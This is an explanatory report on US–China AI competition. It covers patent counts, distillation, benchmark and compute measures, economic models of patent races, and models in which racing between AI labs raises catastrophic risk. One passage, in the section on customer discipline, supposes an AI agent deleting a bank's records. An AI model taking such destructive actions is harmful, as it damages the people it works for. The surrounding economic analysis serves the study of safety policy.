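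Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the three companies had begun sharing information to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to distill their models. They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. They were looking for attempts that violated their terms of service, so their legal complaint is based on a contract.

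Patents would be of little use here because an American patent on distillation would not cover training done in China. Trade secret law also fits poorly, since the developer gives the model's answers to its customers. A contract binds only the customer who accepted it, and a court order against a company abroad may be hard to enforce. In practice, a developer has to notice suspicious use and cut off the account. This is more effective when developers share information, because a copier blocked by one company could otherwise start again with another.

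Bloomberg's account relies on unnamed people familiar with the arrangement and leaves open how much Chinese developers have gained from copying. DeepSeek's published methods are evidence that it did substantial engineering of its own. But three fierce competitors chose to work together on controlling access to their models, which they would be unlikely to do if copying were only a minor nuisance.

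### Patents against better measures of capability

Benchmarks measure what models can do more directly than patents do. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese model by a widely quoted 2.7%. That figure is already old, since DeepSeek released previews of its V4 models in April, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026). Nobody could have guessed such a small American lead from China's six-to-one lead in patents.

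A small percentage gap can also hide a meaningful difference. If two models score 90% and 92.4% on a test, the second score is only 2.7% higher, but the first model makes almost a third more mistakes.

Task-length measures avoid some of this problem. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours. Unlike a test score, a time horizon has no ceiling at 100%. But it depends on which tasks the researchers choose, and a long horizon in programming may not carry over to other work.

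The United States leads in computing power, which is an input to capability. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 American data centres, more than ten times as many as in any other country. This comparison is crude because a small server building counts as much as an enormous AI campus. However, American models also generally use more training compute than Chinese ones, according to estimates.

These are estimates because the leading American developers no longer publish how much computing they use to train their models. Epoch AI can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice and the length of training. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Where it lacks these details, Epoch AI may infer the amount of computing from benchmark scores. An estimate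 made that way is not independent evidence of capability, because it is based on the assumption that better scores mean more computing.

These measures are all imperfect, but each reflects capability better than a patent count does. Patents are probably a better guide to how widely companies are trying to apply AI. WIPO links the 1,144 generative AI families of State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, to uses such as running the electricity network more efficiently and predicting when equipment will fail. China's lead in that kind of work could matter a great deal to its economy. Patent rewards also don't account for China's strength in research, since it had 41 of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

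## Economic models of patent races

Economists began to model patent races formally around 1980. Their models apply to any race in which the prize is worth much more to whoever gets there first, even if the prize is not a patent. Companies that build leading AI models with almost no patents may therefore behave as if they were in a patent race, though they can hardly be racing for patents.

### How an exclusive prize speeds up research

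Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled several identical companies racing to make the same invention. The first to succeed wins a prize V and the others get nothing. Each company chooses its hazard rate of discovery, λ. A company working alone at λ = 0.5 per year has a 39% chance of success within a year and waits two years on average. With several companies, the rates sum to Λ, so the first discovery takes 1/Λ years on average, and each company's chance of being first is λ/Λ.

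Loury's companies pay for all their research at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a response with the same main title, had them pay a yearly cost c(λ) until someone makes the discovery, which is closer to how a company pays researchers. Leaving out any fixed starting cost, each company's expected payoff is

(λV − c(λ)) / (r + Λ)

where r is the yearly discount rate. In a short period dt, the company expects to win λV·dt and pays c(λ)·dt. The race is still running after t years with probability e^(−Λt), and discounting multiplies later sums by e^(−rt). Adding up the net gain over all future moments gives the formula. A faster rival raises Λ and so lowers the payoff, because the race is more likely to end before the company wins.

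Suppose two companies compete for a prize of $100 million, each spends 100λ² million dollars a year on research, and r is 0.05. Each company raises λ until the marginal cost, 200λ, equals the prize minus its own payoff from still being in the race, which it gives up by winning. When both companies choose the same λ, this condition simplifies to 60λ² − 18λ − 1 = 0, so λ is about 0.348. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) derives a general solution that gives the same number.

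If the companies coordinate to maximise their joint profit, they subtract the joint payoff instead, because a discovery by one also ends the other's chance. The condition becomes 40λ² + 2λ − 1 = 0, and λ falls to about 0.135.

| | Racing | Coordinating |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate of each company | 0.348 | 0.135 |
| Average time to discovery | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Present value of the prize | $93.3 million | $84.4 million |
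| Present value of all research costs | $32.5 million | $11.4 million |
| Joint profit | $60.8 million | $73.0 million |

Racing makes the prize worth $9 million more, because it arrives sooner, but adds $21 million in costs. Neither company can avoid this loss by holding back alone. If one keeps to the coordinated rate of 0.135, the other does best by raising its rate to 0.283. This increases the faster company's payoff from $36 million to $43 million and reduces the slower company's to $25 million.

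In Lee and Wilde's model, adding a third company makes each company spend faster on research. In the example, each rate rises to 0.405 and discovery takes about ten months. Loury had found that each company does less research when it has more rivals, although discovery still comes earlier because there are more companies. Vickers points out that the two results are less opposed than they look, because Loury's research cost is a single payment and Lee and Wilde's is a yearly one. In the example, each company spends faster after the third joins, but for a shorter time, so its expected total bill falls from $17.4 million to $13.5 million.

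### Why joint profit is not social welfare

The two companies earn an extra $12 million by coordinating, but society may not be better off, because customers usually gain from an invention too and the companies ignore that gain. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, cites studies showing that society's return on research is higher than the private return.

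Suppose the invention is worth $300 million to society, including the companies' $100 million. After research costs, society gains $247 million if the companies race and $242 million if they coordinate, so the race is better. The two gains would be equal if the invention were worth about $236 million to society. Below that value, the earlier discovery is not worth the duplicated spending.

The social value can also be lower than the prize. If $60 million of the winner's $100 million is profit taken from the maker of an older product, most of the prize is a transfer. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, and that companies may research too fast while taking too few risks in what they try. Loury found that too many companies enter and that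 they invest too much, but he assumed that the prize equals the social value.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes the same distinction for AI developers, whose joint payoff leaves out both the benefits to consumers and any losses to outsiders. Gan's model and the one in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) are among the newer models that add a risk of disaster, which can completely change the conclusion about speed.

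### When the follower gives up

In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, a company's chance of success depends only on its current effort. A company that has worked for ten years without success is no closer than one that started yesterday, so nobody can be ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, argue that such a contest is not really a race, and in their own models a company's experience also affects its chance of success.

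In the simplest model, two companies can each do research at one fixed speed, and both would lose money if both stayed in until the discovery. One starts slightly earlier, and a lead of even one day can be enough to decide the outcome. The leader will always have more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The follower can foresee this and quits immediately, although it might have made the discovery first by luck.

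This result disappears if the follower can overtake the leader. For example, the companies may have to make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one. A follower that gets lucky in the first stage becomes the leader and may even drive the other company out, so staying in the race can be worthwhile.

A follower can also catch up if the leader sees the follower's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues model this as a race over a fixed number of steps. In each period, a company can stand still, take one step, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Close to the finish, tied companies both sprint. A company two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then finishes one step at a time, which costs less per step.

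Suppose the leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. The prize is $100 million, one step costs $8 million and a sprint costs $20 million. If the leader were sure to walk, the follower would sprint and tie, winning half the prize on average. If the leader were sure to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would have wasted $12 million. Each therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium the leader walks 40% of the time, and the follower sprints 24% of the time and otherwise quits. Doubling the prize cuts the leader's chance of walking to 20%.

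In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modelled a race in which discovery is uncertain and competitors react to each other along the way. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Vickers had already solved a small version in which the first to complete a given number of stages wins. The table shows what happens when the leader has one stage left. Effort is measured as a discovery rate, assuming a prize of 1, a yearly cost of half the rate squared and no discounting.

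| Stages the follower has left | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 94% |

The follower never quits in this model, but a company two stages behind makes only about a tenth of the effort of one level with its rival. The leader also reduces its effort, so a large lead slows the whole race.

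Using an earlier model without uncertainty, Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner depends on each side's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A company further from the finish can therefore be the effective leader if its rival knows that the company values the prize much more than the rival does.

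These patterns do not always hold. Gilbert describes simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski in which the follower often works harder than the leader. If past research keeps raising a company's chance of success, the leader can do less new research and rely on what it already knows, which gives the follower a reason to spend more and catch up. A laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's theory, published under the same title as their paper, *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the theory only limited support.

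### Does AI fit the model?

A standard patent race model has one winner, a known end point and a patent that keeps everyone else out. Competition between AI companies does not fit any of these features well.

Several developers sell strong models at the same time, so coming second is worth something. In the worked example, if the winner gets $70 million and the loser $30 million, each company chooses a rate of about 0.169 and discovery takes three years instead of 1.4. If the split is 60 to 40, each chooses 0.118, which is slower than if they coordinated, because each would rather let the other pay for the discovery. The pressure to race comes more from the gap between the two payoffs than from the technology's total value. Estimates of how large the AI market will become are therefore a poor guide to how hard companies will race.

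The AI race also has no agreed finish line. A patent race ends when someone makes the invention, but a developer that releases the best model has to defend its position against the next one. Vickers modelled such a sequence of races between two companies. When price competition is fierce, the company with the better technology wins every race and its lead grows. When competition is milder and each advance is modest, the weaker company has more to gain from the next advance, so the lead changes hands. Recursive self-improvement could create something closer to a finish line if it put the first company to achieve it too far ahead for anyone to catch up. AI researchers strongly disagree about whether it would, and anyone applying a patent-race model has to assume an answer.

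Patents are also a weak way to exclude rivals. Gilbert cites several studies which found that patents give little protection in many industries, where companies rely instead on secrecy or on large investments that are hard to copy. Leading AI developers do the same, but secrecy does not stop a rival from finding and using the same method independently.

Strong patents would also favour established companies. Suppose a company earns $100 million as a monopolist, but would earn only $40 million if an entrant patented a competing technology and earned $40 million too. The monopolist would pay up to $60 million for that patent and the entrant only $40 million, so the monopolist would buy the technology and keep its monopoly. Gilbert stresses that this works only if the highest spender is nearly certain to win and there is no other way into the market. AI has had other ways in, and OpenAI entered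 the market even though Google's patent portfolio is far larger than its own.

Some features of the stage models fit AI. Experience, data and computing power accumulate, so a developer can be ahead in a way that Loury's model does not allow. Developers also see each other's progress with a delay, since unreleased models and recent patent applications are not public. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, a longer delay lets a follower stay in the race from further behind. Secrecy may therefore keep more companies racing than full openness would.

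Openness could also weaken the race by removing the prize. In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Gan notes that real open releases fall well short of this because they come late and developers keep some research private.

### What replaces the patent as the prize

AI companies still gain from being ahead, so a version of the model may apply with another prize in place of the patent. Gan uses commercial leadership, which a developer that arrives earlier is more likely, but not certain, to win. Gan does not measure how strongly this prize attracts developers, but assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research and sets the strength of the attraction to match. The model therefore describes what a commercial race would look like, but is not evidence that developers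 are in one.

Customers are the most obvious part of such a prize. They give a developer less exclusivity than a patent does, because a business can buy from two developers or switch when a better model appears. Racing for a lead in customers is worthwhile mainly when switching is expensive, for example when a company has built its software and staff training around one model.

Researchers can also leave, so a developer's advantage in talent is never permanent. But skilled people often want to work where the best models and the most computing power are, so a small lead could grow.

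AI is probably most like a race with stages in the way companies raise capital. If investors give more money to whichever company is ahead, that company can buy more chips and becomes more likely to complete the next stage. In the models, a company that is far behind would then cut its research or quit. But investors may still fund the follower if they think it can overtake the leader, which would keep the race close and expensive.

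Companies also compete for military contracts, though a government can buy from several suppliers and often prefers to. These contracts are another market for the companies, while military advantage itself belongs to states.

A true patent race is still possible in narrower parts of AI. Two companies working on the same headset display, or the same method for an AI agent to click a button, have good reason to file first because a patent could let one block the other. Such races may matter a lot to those companies, but they don't determine how quickly the strongest models improve.

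### Are China and the United States in a patent race?

Unlike companies, states mostly do not own the patents counted in their national totals. A government can want a larger share of the world's AI patents, influence over technical standards, or security against a rival, and each goal involves a different kind of contest.

Vickers distinguishes tournaments, which have winners and losers, from research competition in which a little more effort brings a little more benefit. Competition over national patent shares is of the second type, because it has no finish and no winner. China's 74% share of AI patent grants does not stop an American inventor from obtaining the next patent, and a country that falls one patent further behind loses almost nothing.

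Governments could still waste money competing for shares. Suppose two governments each value holding all the world's patents at $100 million, and each one's share of patents equals its share of the spending. Each would spend $25 million and get half the patents, the same share as if each had spent $1 million. They would compete this way only if they valued the share itself. China's main patent target is a number of high-value patents per 10,000 of its own people, and whether China meets it doesn't depend on what the United States does. That looks more like domestic planning than a race, even if rivalry with the United States helped to motivate it.

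Standards are closer to a tournament. Once an industry has agreed on one way for devices to communicate, a competing design may be worth very little, and companies that own patents required by the standard can charge everyone who uses the standard. But a standard usually draws on patents from many companies and countries, so the gains are shared. Holding many patents helps only if some of them cover what the standard requires.

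Security comes closest to a race, because one state's lead can be the other's loss. It also adds a motive that the usual models leave out. Vickers and Harris analysed a race in which one side wants only to stop the other from winning, which gives it a strategic advantage. A government is in a similar position if it would be content for neither country to have a certain military system but would fear being the only one without it.

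Patents are a poor prize in that contest, since a foreign government's armed forces are unlikely to give up a useful technique just because a company has patented it. In these models, each company chooses only its own effort, but a state can also slow its rival down, for instance by restricting chip exports, or negotiate limits that bind both sides.

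## Models in which speed reduces safety

In the standard patent-race models, racing can at worst waste research money. If moving faster also makes a disaster more likely, racing may harm rivals, customers and people with no part in the race. Models that include this risk assume a large reward for being first, which need not be a patent.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is

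c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Precautions therefore cost a team some of its lead, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* gives all teams the same enmity and draws their capabilities at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

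Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to the team. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ / (e·n)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, both choose s = 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. If both had chosen full safety, each would have had the same chance of winning and there would have been no risk. But then either could have gained by cutting a little.

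The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually raise it, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

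Enmity between companies may be well below 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that a company may prefer a rival's success to a disaster if being first brings only a modest advantage or a disaster would damage the wider economy. Enmity could be higher between states. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models races between states and finds that a country that is behind will not use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the country is not very capable.

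### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

The table shows that information mostly increases the danger. When all capabilities are public, the leader lowers its safety only enough to stop the second team from overtaking. Suppose the leader's safety is s and its lead in capability is Δ. The second team could win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, but it would get a payoff of s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. It therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e. This means the leader can be careful when it is far in front, but takes almost no precautions when it knows its rival is close.

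This depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a chance of winning that depends on the size of the lead. If k is capability minus safety, state i beats state j with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 1 and a 99% chance at m = 10.

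Public information about capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. Commercial AI competition seems closer to the less decisive case, because research involves a lot of luck and several companies sell strong models at once.

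### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, a smaller share goes to safety.

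When there are more than a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose AGI would bring its developer $100 billion, but has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that costs every company $300 billion. The winner's expected return is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, a loss of $20 billion. A company that drops out while a rival carries on has an expected loss of $90 billion, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of earning the $100 billion. Each company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, each would rather do so itself.

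In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Bueno de Mesquita adds that this could explain why companies call for industry-wide rules while investing billions in the technology. Such calls may be self-interested, since a rule that binds every company relieves the pressure on each.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter rivals from deploying, and even widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss. This result applies to races in which the winner takes a very large prize and later arrivals get little.

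Extra resources can make a race safer or more dangerous. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also lower the risk, because they have enough to spend on both speed and safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing power reduces safety if stronger systems take much more effort to make safe. A large enough subsidy for a single developer increases safety, because that developer can afford both to win and to be careful.

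### When rules help and when they harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who risk mainly their own project when they ignore safety. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions, but with probability p it loses everything it has earned. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players in a simulated population tend to copy those who earn more.

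When the final prize is close and large, it matters much more than the income along the way. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, p is 0.6, and the prize is worth 100 for each round of work that a safe developer needs. Each developer's expected payoff per round is then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 60 | 30 |

Each side does better by ignoring safety, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 50 by both working safely. A rule that made both work safely would leave both better off.

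At other levels of risk, a rule would achieve less. Developers as a group do better with safe work if p > 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 here. But the population settles on safe work only if p > 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5 prizes. A safe developer wins only half a prize, when its rival is also safe. The 3 in the formula is the ratio of these totals.

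When the risk of an accident is above 0.78, developers work safely without being required to. Below 0.33, Han and colleagues argue, requiring safe work would reduce welfare, because the benefit of getting the technology sooner outweighs the harm from accidents. In a long race, regular income matters more and safe developers do better than in a short one, but under some conditions a regulator should encourage risk-taking.

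Two assumptions affect how far to trust these zones. In the model, a safe developer gets no prize when an unsafe rival has an accident. In practice it might well take over the market, so the model probably understates the reward for caution. More importantly, welfare in the model is the developers' own average payoff. Han and colleagues report the same zones when an accident also harms the other developers, but this measure excludes people outside the race. A 30% chance of an accident may therefore be acceptable to two companies that want to finish sooner but unacceptable to everybody else.

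### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan's model combines the choice of research speed, a disaster that hits every developer, and a contest for commercial leadership. It covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on capability research. They spend 5% on safety research and use the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speeds up as models improve.

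The hazard rate of a disaster at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·(dF/dt)] · e^(−S)

where F is the model's capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h is the danger of having a model that capable in use, and k is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. A year of safety research multiplies every later hazard by about 0.36. A slower lab therefore reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge but spends longer there, and in the baseline the extra knowledge matters more. A disaster at any lab wipes out all three labs' stakes.

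The labs also compete for a prize worth half of the industry's final value. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of both its rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

If all three labs slowed down by one month, total hazard would fall by V. A lab that slows down alone reduces it by only V/3. That lab's expected payoff falls by 0.25% because the money arrives later and by another 2.5% because it is less likely to win. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means V must be at least about 8.3%. If a common rule slows all three labs together, their odds of winning don't change, and the delay is worthwhile once V reaches 0.25%.

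In a model with three labs, racing labs use 50% of their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs, they use 0.06% and finish in 69 months, and the probability falls to 5.8%. They can finish with so small a share only because their computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in the meantime.

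These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The racing figures are inputs to the model. Gan assumed the 50%, and the 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model calculates the common-rule figures, but they depend on an assumed rate at which safety research reduces danger. If safety research did not reduce danger, going slower would only prolong the labs' exposure to it, so they would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule.

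Gan also repeats the exercise with a lower risk:

| | Racing risk set at 75% | Racing risk set at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing only the contest | 91% | 69% |
| The contest's share, averaged over both orders of removal | 65% | 44% |

The last two rows differ because the contest and the shared risk reinforce each other, so whichever one Gan removes first accounts for more of the gap. In the 25% case, the contest no longer explains most of the gap on average. Racing is still much riskier than coordination, but the claim that competition for the prize is the main cause is considerably weaker.

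A less drastic rule, which may delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, lowers the risk only from 75% to 47%. If a single lab adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals slow from 50% to 35% in response, and the risk is still 57%. The outlook in the Harris School article is more hopeful, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one company credibly promises to slow down, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and a small act of restraint in the baseline has almost no effect on them.

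More safety spending does not fix the problem either. If every lab had to spend 25% on safety, racing labs would raise their research share to 75% by taking computing power from customers, and the risk would still be 53.6%. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls but not speed.

Even the common rule serves only the labs' interests. Suppose each of the three labs has a stake worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would cost everyone else $50 trillion. An extra percentage point of risk then has an expected cost of $10 billion for each lab, $30 billion for the three together, and $500 billion for the rest of the world. Coordination between the labs removes the pressure they put on each other, but they still don't have to account for the much larger cost to everyone else.

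### When rivals would slow down without a rule

Labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep to it, so they cannot punish a rival for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate g. A disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen only if the more advanced company's capability is above the threshold. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does.

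Whether the companies race or pace themselves along the threshold depends on the hazard they would face by racing:

| Hazard from racing | Example: α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| In between | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

If both companies race instead of pacing, each company's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and neither is deterred by a hazard smaller than that. A company that paces while its rival is certain to race gives up more, (1 − g)α, so it will pace only if the hazard is larger than that amount. When the hazard lies between the two amounts, each company races if it expects the other to race and paces if it expects the other to pace. Both would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone.

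Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier. At g = 0.9, the two limits in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high risk restrains companies because a leader that slows down reduces the danger for both. A high risk does not restrain countries in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because a country that holds back expects to suffer the catastrophe anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits AI better if restraint by the most advanced developer lowers the risk, and the other model fits better if restraint only passes the lead to a less careful developer.

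Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both companies know where the safety threshold is. In reality, developers and outside experts disagree widely about where it is, and a company that wants to race can always argue that it is higher. On the other hand, the companies in the model care only about their own profits, and any concern for the public would make pacing easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. With the numbers in the example and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 on the model's scale. Secretly racing is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and responds, but almost 0.417 if the rival notices only after a very long time, so beyond a certain delay it is worth more than pacing. If the hazard is high enough, pacing is the better choice however long the delay. If it is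 low enough, racing is better even when the rival notices at once.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, public information is often dangerous. Teams in that model choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to learn how close the race is. Companies that interact repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival is keeping to a slower pace.

### Could patents do the work of open publication?

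In Gan's model, if labs immediately published every capability finding, the contest would end and labs would slow to the coordinated pace. Each lab's research would then advance a single shared frontier, so it would bring forward the lab's own arrival and raise the danger in the same proportion. Each lab would therefore weigh the two exactly as a common rule does. If the contest ended but labs kept separate frontiers, the risk would be 12%, about twice as high as with immediate publication.

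Patents also require disclosure, but they are a poor substitute because applications are usually published only after 18 months. That is as long as the whole takeoff period in Gan's racing scenario, so rivals would see a method filed on the first day only as the race ended. Until then the inventor would have a head start, and developers would again compete to be first.

Developers also choose what to disclose, and mostly keep their training methods secret. DeepSeek's public papers come closer to Gan's ideal than any patent, because rivals can use their methods immediately.

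A patent also lets rivals read about an invention without letting them use it. Gan's result requires that every lab can build on the frontier, but an enforceable patent on an important training method would stop other labs from using that method and make winning more valuable. A promise not to enforce the patent would remove this problem, but rivals would still have to wait for the patent application to be published. Patents exclude foreign rivals less, since American developers may use a method that its inventor has patented only in China, though they usually learn of it a year and a half late.

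Patents also would not show how capable a rival's unreleased models are, which is the information that matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI has filed some applications only days before a launch, so a competitor would learn far more, and sooner, by trying the product. An outside evaluator with access to internal models could shorten the delay much more than patents could.

Complete openness has drawbacks that Gan's model leaves out. Foreign rivals could read the findings too, so if American labs published everything, they might slow the race in the United States while speeding up competitors in China. Labs would also have to trust each other to publish everything, since one that kept a valuable finding private would regain its lead.

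### When competition rewards safety

In Han and colleagues' model, developers in a race choose safe work without any rule requiring it if an accident is likely enough to ruin the one who causes it. That risk has to be high. If unsafe work is 50% faster, a developer must face at least a 78% chance of losing everything. If it is 10% faster, the threshold falls to about 70%.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can even make companies too slow. Two companies each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately first. The first to release wins a larger market share, but its release shows the other company whether the technology is safe. If both systems rest on similar foundations, a company can easily learn from its rival's mistakes by waiting. When private tests are unreliable, fewer companies may release early than would maximize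 their joint profit.

When the chance that the technology is unsafe is low, both companies rush to release it. As that chance rises, they become too cautious, and eventually neither releases early. A rush is more likely when the first-mover advantage is large. It can also happen simply because each company expects the other to go first, even though both waiting would also be stable.

Liability can bring a company's interests closer to the public's. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist chooses the right time to release if

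(harm to others ÷ the company's liability) = (benefit to consumers ÷ the company's profit)

where harm to others means the part the company does not pay for. Suppose a safe system would bring its developer $100 million and consumers $200 million, while an unsafe one would do $900 million of damage. The developer should pay $300 million. That is a third of the damage, just as its profit is a third of the total benefit. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would be more cautious than society would want, since it would bear the whole loss but receive only part of the gain.

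When a company has a competitor, setting liability at the right level is no longer enough, because each company can still gain customers by moving first. Liability also fails for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Threatening to collect $50 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion has little more effect than threatening to collect $1 trillion.

Customers can provide some of the same discipline. A bank that buys an AI agent loses money if the agent deletes its records, and will pay more for one that does not. Developers then compete on reliability, and testing helps them win business. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that companies' commercial strategies may lead users to demand either more safety and security or less. A hospital buying a system to run its operations may demand more than the users of an advertiser-funded chatbot.

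Gan's model leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoff, so it may overstate how readily labs would move computing power from paying customers to research. But revenue could strengthen the race if customers always switch to the newest AI system.

Buyers pay for safety mainly to avoid harm to themselves. They have good reason to reject an agent that leaks their data, but much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help them attack someone else. They may also not be able to tell whether a model that performs well in ordinary use would behave dangerously in rare situations. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to make products more reliable well before it does much to protect other people.

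## Experiments on how people behave in races

The models in the last two sections assume that competitors work out their best move. Economists have tested some of these models by paying people small sums to race each other. Participants usually compete hardest when they are level with a rival, and they tend to take risks when a rival does. It is much less certain that falling behind makes people more reckless, although that was the main finding of a 2026 experiment on AI races.

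### An AI race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them with strangers and asked each to run a company in a technological race. The game resembles the model in *To regulate or not*, which Han co-wrote.

In each round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves them forward by one step, and Unsafe development, which moves them by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race takes nine rounds on average and nobody knows when it will end. The player who has gone further wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 points each. Players also earn a little in every round:

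| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

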